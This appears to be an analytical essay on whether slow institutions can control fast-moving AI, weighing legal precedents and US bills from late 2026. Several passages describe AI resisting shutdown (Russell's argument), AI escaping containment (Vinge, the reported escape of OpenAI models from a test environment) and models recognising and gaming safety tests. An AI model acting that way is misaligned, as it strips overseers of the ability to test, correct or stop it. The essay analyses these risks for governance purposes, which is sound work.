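# When can slower institutions effectively constrain a faster-moving technology?

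## The argument that a controllable AI cannot be dangerous

For about eight decades, governments have tried to control technologies that can do serious harm, including nuclear weapons, pathogen research and encryption, with mixed results. They are now trying to control artificial intelligence (AI) too. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, took effect in 2026. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) counts some 370 AI measures before US state legislatures that year. A common objection is that this effort is wasted because law is slow and AI is fast. A stronger version includes the claim that any AI that a bureaucracy manages to control must be too weak to threaten anyone.

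An institution here means a body that makes or enforces binding rules by set procedures, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A threat is a real prospect of serious harm to many people. A chatbot able to guide a terrorist through releasing a pathogen would pose one. A dual-use technology is useful both for peaceful purposes and for causing serious harm. For example, software that finds security holes helps people patch them or break in.

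Control is the power to stop or limit a technology at some stage. Five stages matter for AI, and Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes American proposals that illustrate the last four:

- inputs, the materials and equipment a technology depends on (export controls on AI chips)
- development, the building and training of a system (a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders)
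- release, the step that puts a system into other people's hands (a House bill under which testers assigned by the government would check models first)
- use, what people do with it (a duty on AI companies to know their customers, as banks must)
- behaviour, what a running system does (a requirement that the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models)

### The premises, and two ways to use them

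The argument runs as follows.

1. To control a technology, an institution must keep up with it.
2. Government institutions are slow.
3. An AI able to threaten people on a large scale would outrun and outwit them.

Therefore any AI they can control is too weak to threaten anyone, and regulation is either needless or futile.

Suppose an AI can threaten people on a large scale. By premise 3, it outruns the institutions that would control it. Control requires keeping up, so those institutions cannot control it. It follows that any AI they can control is not a large-scale threat. The slowness of government only supports premise 3, by making it easier to believe that an AI would outrun a ministry.

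The claim that a controllable AI cannot be dangerous is only a conditional and doesn't settle which AIs are dangerous or which are under control, so people with opposite views of AI can both use it. A sceptic about AI risk observes that companies and governments control their AI systems, concludes that the systems are harmless, and calls regulation needless. A fatalist believes that AI is dangerous or soon will be, concludes that nobody can control it, and calls regulation futile. They disagree about nearly every fact, but both argue against regulation. Matthijs Maas, whose book on global AI governance is the subject of the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), criticises two similar groups: people who think AI's future is too speculative for meaningful decisions today, and people who think it is too inevitable.

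Legislators can be fatalistic too. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal believed that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away but still considered attempts to pause or curb its development unfeasible.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote that AI will not decide to kill humanity because it is code that people build, own and control. Later in the same essay, he discusses the danger that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI. He calls a ban futile because AI is "math and code", unlike plutonium, and stopping its spread would take a totalitarian world government. "Control" means owners directing their own machines in the first passage, but a state restraining everyone else's in the second.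 Andreessen accepts that even controllable AI carries a real risk of misuse, which he would address with existing criminal law and with AI used for defence.

The more careful sceptics also see a need for regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without drastic intervention, partly because organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. But they attribute some of that slowness to regulators, and they want rules for new high-stakes uses as these appear. They think governments cannot enforce nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. Their later essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), calls for serious institutional reform.

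The three premises also are not enough to justify the word "futile." Even if nobody could restrain an AI once it was running, somebody might have been able to withhold the chips it needed or stop its training run. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) shares the fear of losing control but treats it as a reason to use that control early.

### Where the parts come from

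The whole argument appears to have no canonical author. Its parts have several.

People often say that government is slow, and scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* remarks that press coverage always portrays policymakers as knowing too little to regulate AI and arriving too late. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% of a panel of experts on European AI policy thought it likely or very likely that AI would move too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps. One panellist objected that the lag of regulation behind innovation is "an old argument and not universally true", and pointed to European laws written without reference to any particular technology. The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that a well-designed legal system rarely needs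 to respond to new technology at all. If so, premise 1 is wrong for much of the law, because a general prohibition on fraud or killing does not have to change when technology does. Such prohibitions help less where the law must act before harm occurs.

Slowness is also easy to confuse with reluctance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a refusal, which is no evidence of what a willing government could do. Some of what looks like institutional incapacity is a spending decision. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for federal oversight of drugs.

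The claim that a dangerous AI would outrun its controllers goes back at least to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*. Vinge expected machines with greater than human intelligence within thirty years and asked whether people could confine them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year of the prisoner's planning takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge thought escape was almost certain, even for a mind that was like ours but faster. A mind of a better kind would be even harder to confine.

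He then considered building rules into the machine. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would produce a device "clearly inferior" to the unfettered versions, and that competition among people would favour the more dangerous kind. This argument comes closer than anything else in these texts to the conclusion that a controllable AI is a weak one, but it falls well short, because a machine inferior to an unrestrained rival can still kill people.

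In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for the "outwit" half. Perhaps the most common reply he hears from AI researchers is that people can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent system would have foreseen this and taken steps against it, because it cannot reach its objective while switched off. His argument applies to one way of building AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. Russell wants researchers to replace that design, and he says the risks are neither minimal nor impossible to overcome. On this view, premise 3 is true of that design, and engineers could change that by building AI differently.

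Vinge argued that trying to stop the development of superhuman machines would be futile. Even if every government feared them, he wrote, work would continue because the economic and military advantage is so great that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies and governments have since used this reasoning to argue for dismantling safety oversight, and contends that doing so damages the national security it is supposed to protect. Vinge was less fatalistic than this quotation suggests. He thought people could not prevent the arrival of superhuman machines but were free to set its initial conditions.

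Thirty years later, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a similar position, that superintelligence would be very hard to stop but could be regulated during development and release. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway, because the benefits are enormous, building it gets cheaper each year, the number of developers is growing, and it lies on the technological path the world is already following. *Governance of superintelligence* also proposes an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It suggests tracking computing power and energy use to enforce these rules, and raises the possibility of an agreed cap on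 how fast frontier capability may grow each year.

Governments can regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine, and already do. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, makes the fullest case that they cannot constrain the development of more capable systems worldwide, and gives three reasons.

The first obstacle is verification. A nuclear weapons programme requires enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which inspectors and satellites can find. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for the DNA of known pathogens. According to Koonin, AI leaves none, because a training run on rented computers looks from outside like a weather forecast, and anyone with the finished model can copy it in seconds. The second obstacle is self-interest. States keep agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and AI brings both military and economic power.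 The third is the breadth of AI's benefits. Under nuclear restraint, most states had to give up a weapon, but under restraint on AI they would have to give up better diagnoses, drugs and harvests, so oncologists and farmers would oppose it.

Koonin mentions speed only in passing, as one reason why safety tests before release would work poorly. An institution that could react overnight would meet the same three obstacles, so the paper supports fatalism more strongly than the familiar complaint about slow government does. But Koonin denies that governance is impossible and recommends that the US government require developers to keep safety records open to officials, invest in defences, and seek narrow agreements on such things as AI-assisted design of biological weapons. Koonin also describes the field inconsistently, saying at one point that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue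 frontier development and at another that a small number of private companies dominate it. If the second description is closer to the truth, inspectors could focus on those few companies.

### Misuse, accident and machines that resist

Premise 3 casts the AI as an opponent. That fits only one of the three ways in which AI can threaten people.

Misuse is harm that people do using AI as a tool. Kornbluh reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office described how its investigators posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under twelve hours. The chatbots produced these plans by doing what the user asked, without outwitting anyone.

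Accidents cause harm that neither the people nor the machine intended. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was picking out patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. A similar fault in software that ran a power grid could hurt far more people, again without the software having to outsmart anyone.

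The remaining possibility is an AI that acts against its operators, like Russell's machine that prevents its own shutdown. According to Kornbluh, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warned in the autumn of 2026 of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Andreessen dismisses the idea as a category error.

For misuse and accident, then, premise 3 has to mean that criminals with AI will act faster than the police can respond, or that faults will spread before anyone can withdraw the product. Either may be true, but neither follows from the machine's intelligence, and each would need quite different evidence from the claim that machines will resist control.

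### A universal claim and a practical one

People also state the conclusion as either a universal or a practical claim. The universal claim is that no institution can control any AI able to threaten people on a large scale. A single AI that is both dangerous and under control refutes it. The practical claim is that attempts to control such an AI will usually fail. Only a pattern of cases can support or undermine this claim. It is much more plausible than the universal claim, but it gives a weaker reason for doing nothing, because a measure that will probably fail can still be worth trying when the harm is great enough.

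In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue from historical cases that bans can delay a technology but never prevent it. They liken humanity to a stream running down a valley. They also run a company that aims to automate all work, and they welcome that prospect. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

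They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. This narrows their thesis to technologies that quickly give an overwhelming advantage, and they allow that governments may delay or regulate the use of even these. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago rejects its determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come first.

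Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) had already listed counterexamples, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food, recombinant DNA research, human cloning, and trials of vaccines against strep A, which US regulators barred from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease kills half a million people a year. Grace suspects that people tend to treat every force as either zero or infinite, so they dismiss a rule as worthless if it misses some dangerous projects and a delay as no delay if it cannot last forever.

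Both lists are hand-picked, and neither includes a count of all the attempts governments made, so we can't calculate a failure rate from either. Nuclear weapons appear on both. Barnett and colleagues class them as a failure of control because several states acquired them, while Grace classes them as a success because most states did not. They disagree about what should count as control, which has to be settled case by case by specifying which stage is controlled, against whom, and for how long.

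### What historical cases can show

A past case can resemble AI in some striking way and differ in the way that matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tried to guard against this in 2013. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, the researcher Jonah Sinick compared past crises with the future arrival of AGI, artificial general intelligence. The study listed six features that would make a case informative:

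- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time
- the world has very little experience of it
- a good outcome may require solving a hard problem of global coordination
- adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit humanity as a whole

Few of the cases were close parallels to AI. The incentives differ for climate change, since its worst harms fall on poor countries and spare the people who make policy. Smallpox had been around for millennia before anyone set out to eradicate it. Geomagnetic storms were too small a danger. The 2008 financial crisis came closest, because it hurt people in power, who still failed to foresee it or coordinate against it. Sinick judged it a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will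 deal with AI successfully, but based that judgement on reading one book about the crisis. An even briefer look at ozone-depleting chemicals suggested that governments may have acted surprisingly quickly, though this is debated.

MIRI warned that it could draw no confident conclusions from so few cases, and it left nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA for later. Its criteria compare the situations that policy-makers face, but they omit whether the technology involves anything an inspector could find or seize, which Koonin considers the whole difference between uranium and software. They also omit whether the technology could plan against the people guarding it, and none of the cases that Sinick examined involved a technology that could.

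## What an institution must do fast, and what it can prepare

Premise 1 is that an institution must keep up with a technology to control it. It draws on the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, trace the term to legal scholarship from 2007 and 2011 and describe the problem as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up. One of those scholars, Gary Marchant, defines it more narrowly in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), as arising when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through law. A statute that stays the same while its subject changes has fallen behind under the broad definition, but it is a problem under Marchant's only if people come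 to harm that a newer statute would have prevented.

Marchant's definition suggests a better test than keeping up. An institution's response time is the time it needs to notice a danger, decide what to do and make the decision effective. It can prevent a harm if

noticing + deciding + enforcing < time from first warning to irreversible harm

The first warning is the earliest evidence that someone could have acted on, whether or not anyone did. Harm becomes irreversible once no available action would prevent it, which can be long before anyone gets hurt.

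The technology's rate of improvement does not appear in this condition. Rapid progress matters when it shortens the interval on the right, for example when a capability first seen in a laboratory reaches the public within weeks. But a technology that does not improve at all can also spread too fast for any government to respond. In January 2003 Slammer, a computer worm that copied itself from server to server, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, before any regulator could have reacted. However, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited in July 2002, so the interval from the first warning was six months, and the owners of the infected machines had not installed the fix in that time.

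### How far behind the law is

AI is moving much faster than legislation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

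The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. At the recent rate, the index would rise by about 46 points in that time. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after it, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations.

The Act's duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2027. It also moves the date for AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, from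 August 2027 to August 2028. On this timetable, the rules for job-screening software take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

*Governing rapid technological change* reports that 18 of the 22 experts questioned in mid-2024 (81%) thought AI would probably move too fast for governments. Only two worked in industry, and most of the rest were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. The result therefore reflects the views of a small group of European specialists before the AI Act was in force.

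None of these figures measures how long a regulator has before something irreversible happens. A rise of 14 points might create a new danger, or it might only make models better at harmless tasks such as preparing tax returns. The experts predicted "regulatory gaps", but a gap does little damage if nobody can do much harm through it or if a general law already covers the harm.

### Where the time goes

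Noticing a risk may be the hardest part of responding to AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The report also found that safety tests before release had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Warning signs that exist before release could therefore go unnoticed until afterwards.

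Institutions decide slowly partly by design. One expert in the European survey said that democracies take time because they consult all the groups a decision affects. Another said that many people saw the AI Act as rushed even after years of drafting. Other delays do little good. *Law Proofing the Future* describes the "ossification" of American rulemaking, in which agencies face so many procedural and analytical requirements that they avoid making or updating formal rules. They issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but less transparent and harder for the public to hold them to.

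Marchant thinks such informal measures are often the best option. He took part in discussions about nanotechnology in which some people insisted on binding law, and fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to it. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 programmes of "soft law" for AI, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and other measures that no court will directly enforce. About two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Soft law therefore mostly saves time in deciding on rules, often by sacrificing enforcement.

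Enforcement takes longer than the date on a statute suggests. The Commission said it postponed the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, 84% of the European survey's panel rated sufficient resources for enforcers as important, more than for any other option. Powers to update the Act without passing a new one came next, with 78%. A technology-neutral definition of AI, the usual approach to making a law last, got 61%.

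An institution can do much of this work before the warning comes. It can decide in advance what will count as danger and what the consequences will be, so that later it only has to notice the danger and enforce them. This preparation requires foresight, and *Law Proofing the Future* doubts that legislatures have it, arguing that they must guess how a technology will develop and that they write down answers before the questions have settled. How much foresight an institution needs depends on the method, and slow institutions have used at least four.

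### Rules that machines carry out

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation that September. A trading firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs began passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

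An automatic rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped the fall in the futures market. Just after 2:45 p.m. New York time, the price dropped so steeply that the system paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then rose. The broader circuit breakers, which regulators and exchanges had introduced after the crash of October 1987, halt trading in all US shares. They did not trigger that day because they required a fall of at least 10%.

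The SEC closed part of this gap within five weeks, well before it had finished its explanation. In June 2010 it approved a trial rule under which exchanges paused trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this rule with moving price bands, outside which no trade can take place. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. On four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, share prices fell by 7% and trading stopped for fifteen minutes without any official having to decide to stop it.

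Regulators could write such a rule without knowing what would cause the next crash. They needed a number that moves when something is wrong, a place through which all the trades pass, and confidence that a short pause would do little damage. They still got some details wrong. On 24 August 2015 the price bands set off nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

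A circuit breaker for AI would need a similar number that anybody can read from a running system and that rises before harm occurs. Some candidates, such as how many copies of a model are running or how much computing power they use, are easy to measure but indicate danger only loosely. Tests of dangerous behaviour measure danger more directly, but Bengio and colleagues found that models are increasingly able to recognise such tests.

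### Bans on things that nobody has made yet

Illegal drug makers once had the kind of advantage over the law that people now attribute to AI developers. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin. A chemist can change a few atoms of the molecule to produce a drug that has similar effects but is not on any list of banned substances. Since 1984, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has been able to ban a new substance temporarily, but it must first identify the substance and then give at least thirty days' notice. Between July 2015 and the start of February 2018, it used this power against 17 variants of fentanyl, one or a few at a time. Each ban gave chemists a reason to switch to another variant.

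On 6 February 2018 the DEA banned the whole class. Its order lists five kinds of change to particular parts of the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one ring of atoms with another or adding certain groups to a ring. The ban applies to any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes, from the moment somebody makes it, unless another rule already covers that substance. The order removed the need for a new decision on each substance, although a laboratory still has to identify what the police have seized.

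The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law-enforcement encounters with these substances fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. This figure counts encounters rather than new molecules. The order was probably not the only cause of the fall, since China, the source of many of the variants, banned the class in May 2019.

Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly ordinary fentanyl, rose in the United States from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 70,000 in 2021. Ordinary fentanyl had been under legal control for decades, so controlling its variants faster could not solve the problem of enforcing the law on fentanyl itself. Some suppliers also turned to nitazenes, a different family of opioids that the class-wide control on fentanyl variants did not cover.

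The ban depended on decades of pharmacology. Chemists knew which parts of the molecule they could change without losing its effect, so regulators could define a broad class that included drugs that did not yet exist. Critics objected that the class also contains harmless substances and perhaps useful medicines, and that the ban would make research on them harder. Congress kept extending the temporary order and made it permanent only in July 2025.

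Legislators can write rules for classes of AI systems too, and they usually define the class by the computing power used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such a rule covers models that nobody has built yet. But computing power is a much cruder guide to a model's capabilities than chemical structure is to an opioid's effects, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

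### A treaty with adjustable limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that a slow institution can succeed against a danger that develops slowly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty, which took another sixteen months to come into force. They had that long because the damage builds up over decades. But they had less time than the pace of the damage suggested, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for fifty to a hundred years. If they had waited until people were visibly suffering, they would have acted far too late.

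The first limits were weak, but the negotiators knew they might be and gave the parties a way to tighten them. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, the parties can adjust the limits on any substance already on its list. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority with enough support among both developing and developed countries. The new limits bind every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against them, and no parliament has to ratify them. The table gives the limits for developed countries. Developing countries had about ten more years to meet them.

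| Meeting | Limits on CFCs, compared with 1986 | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, 100% by 1996 | September 1993 |

In five years the parties went from agreeing to halve CFCs by the end of the century to agreeing to end nearly all production in developed countries by 1996. The London meeting shows how much time the procedure saved. The tighter CFC limits agreed there took effect about eight months later, while adding new chemicals to the treaty required an ordinary amendment and national ratification, which took more than two years.

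Although the negotiators in 1987 did not know how deep the cuts would eventually have to go, they had to know which substances to list, how much of each the world produced, and who would keep the science up to date. The Protocol provides for expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. The procedure had little power over substances that were not on the list. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, came under the treaty only when an amendment agreed in 2016 took effect in 2019.

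The AI Act uses the idea on a smaller scale. The Commission can change the computing threshold and add to the list of high-risk uses without a new law, though Parliament and member states can object. One expert in the European survey was somewhat hopeful about these powers but added that in the past such updates "have been slow".

### Powers that already exist

A standing power is legal authority that an institution can use without a new law. Emergency powers in aviation, food safety and public health are examples. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Without needing new legislation, China grounded the model the next day and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March.

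But the FAA had held the same power the previous October, when another 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a fix the model could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the model three days after the second crash, which was more than four months after the first.

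Governments have already used existing legal powers to restrict AI products. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, relying on the General Data Protection Regulation, a 2016 EU law that does not mention chatbots. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data, and restored the service four weeks later. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

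A standing power works only if the legislature described the danger broadly enough to cover something it had not imagined, and named who may act and against whom. Such powers have become harder to rely on in the United States. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law and has let the President dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI may therefore lose in court, and an agency whose leaders the President can dismiss may not try. A precise new power is legally safer, but a legislature has to pass it first.

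Legislators can also prepare for an agency's failure to act. Kornbluh recommends firm deadlines with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them, and cites hazardous waste as a precedent. In 1984 Congress set a series of dates after which companies could no longer put untreated hazardous waste in the ground, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had by then set standards for treating it. Delay would have produced the strictest outcome, so the industry had as much reason as environmentalists to want the agency to hurry. This approach requires legislators to choose a default they could accept. A default ban on releasing new AI models would put great pressure on an agency and on companies, but it might be so costly that Congress would repeal it before it took effect.

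### The bills before Congress in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law written for frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had spent months negotiating a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan said the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks moved her to support it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

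A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its duties as growing with the size of the developer. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The bill also included an emergency authority.

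The same week, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, within days of OpenAI disclosing that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to take emergency action against systems capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

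Congress can thus draft a bill within days of an incident, but passing one takes longer. On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Three days later, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

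After the elections the proposals became stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as they stood on 4 December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although doing so was the main purpose of Obernolte's effort a few months earlier.

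- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Schiff's MONITOR Act, which the senator introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent organisations but adds a licence. A company would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and the text that Targeted News Service lists for 2 December is a discussion draft.

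The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that would act on both sides of the inequality. Like most regulation, it tries to shorten the response, but it would also let the federal AI testing centre require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight over their research. If such limits held, they would lengthen the time between a warning and the harm. However, they would bind only developers within reach of American law, and the testing centre would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce them.

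The draft's timetable is much less ambitious. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028. At the recent rate, the Epoch index would rise by 21 points over those 18 months, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to write standards and hire people able to test frontier models, but it need not be so long. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The White House has moved faster still, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

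The SAFE AI Act would, almost immediately, let the Commerce Secretary order a company to halt a model in an emergency, which Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) limits to "a serious and immediate danger". This is a standing power like the one the FAA used, and it would cut the time needed for a decision to days or hours. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog's commentary on the November proposals, asks whether anyone knows what evidence would justify such an order, who would give it, and whether the shutdown procedure has ever been tried. The secretary would also need someone to raise the alarm. If the evaluators inside the companies are among the measures that wait 18 months, the government could stop a dangerous model from the first day, but until 2028 it would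 depend on the developer, or on luck, to learn of the danger.

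## Whether an AI can be dangerous and still controllable

Premise 3 is that an AI able to threaten people on a large scale would outrun and outwit the institutions that try to control it. Two levels of capability make this claim more precise. The harm threshold, *h*, is the level at which an AI can contribute to serious, large-scale harm. The escape threshold, *e*, is the level at which institutions can no longer stop the AI or the people who run it. The argument that a controllable AI cannot be dangerous needs

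*e* ≤ *h*

In that case institutions lose control of an AI before it becomes dangerous, or just as it does, so any AI they still control is harmless. But if *e* is higher than *h*, there is a period in which the most capable AI is both dangerous and controllable. When capability rises at a steady rate *r*, that period lasts

(*e* − *h*) / *r*

*e* seems to be higher than *h*, even for cyberattacks. The best reason to doubt this is that the same skills might take an AI past both, since a model that can break into a well-defended company might also be able to break out of its developer's network. But it would then need computers to run on, a way to pay for them, and a way to stay hidden from everyone trying to shut it down. The gap is probably wider for misuse. A chatbot that can guide a terrorist through releasing a pathogen is past *h*, but it may have no ability to escape, and its developer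 can still switch it off.

### How long a gap would last

Suppose the thresholds are 14 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, AI would be dangerous but still controllable for one year. At double that rate, the period would shrink to six months.

A change of pace on that scale is realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, 1.7 times as fast.

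The table shows how far the best models would advance while an institution responds.

| Response | Rise at 14 points a year | Rise at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| A law that takes three years | 42 points | 84 points |
| An order that a company obeys in five days | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

To finish in time, an institution must start while the best model is still at least that far below *e*. With a gap of 14 points, legislators who need three years would have to start two years before any AI became dangerous, or two and a half years before at the faster pace. They would have to persuade voters and companies to accept costs before a dangerous model existed. An official who already has the power to issue an order could wait until a dangerous model had appeared and still have months to spare.

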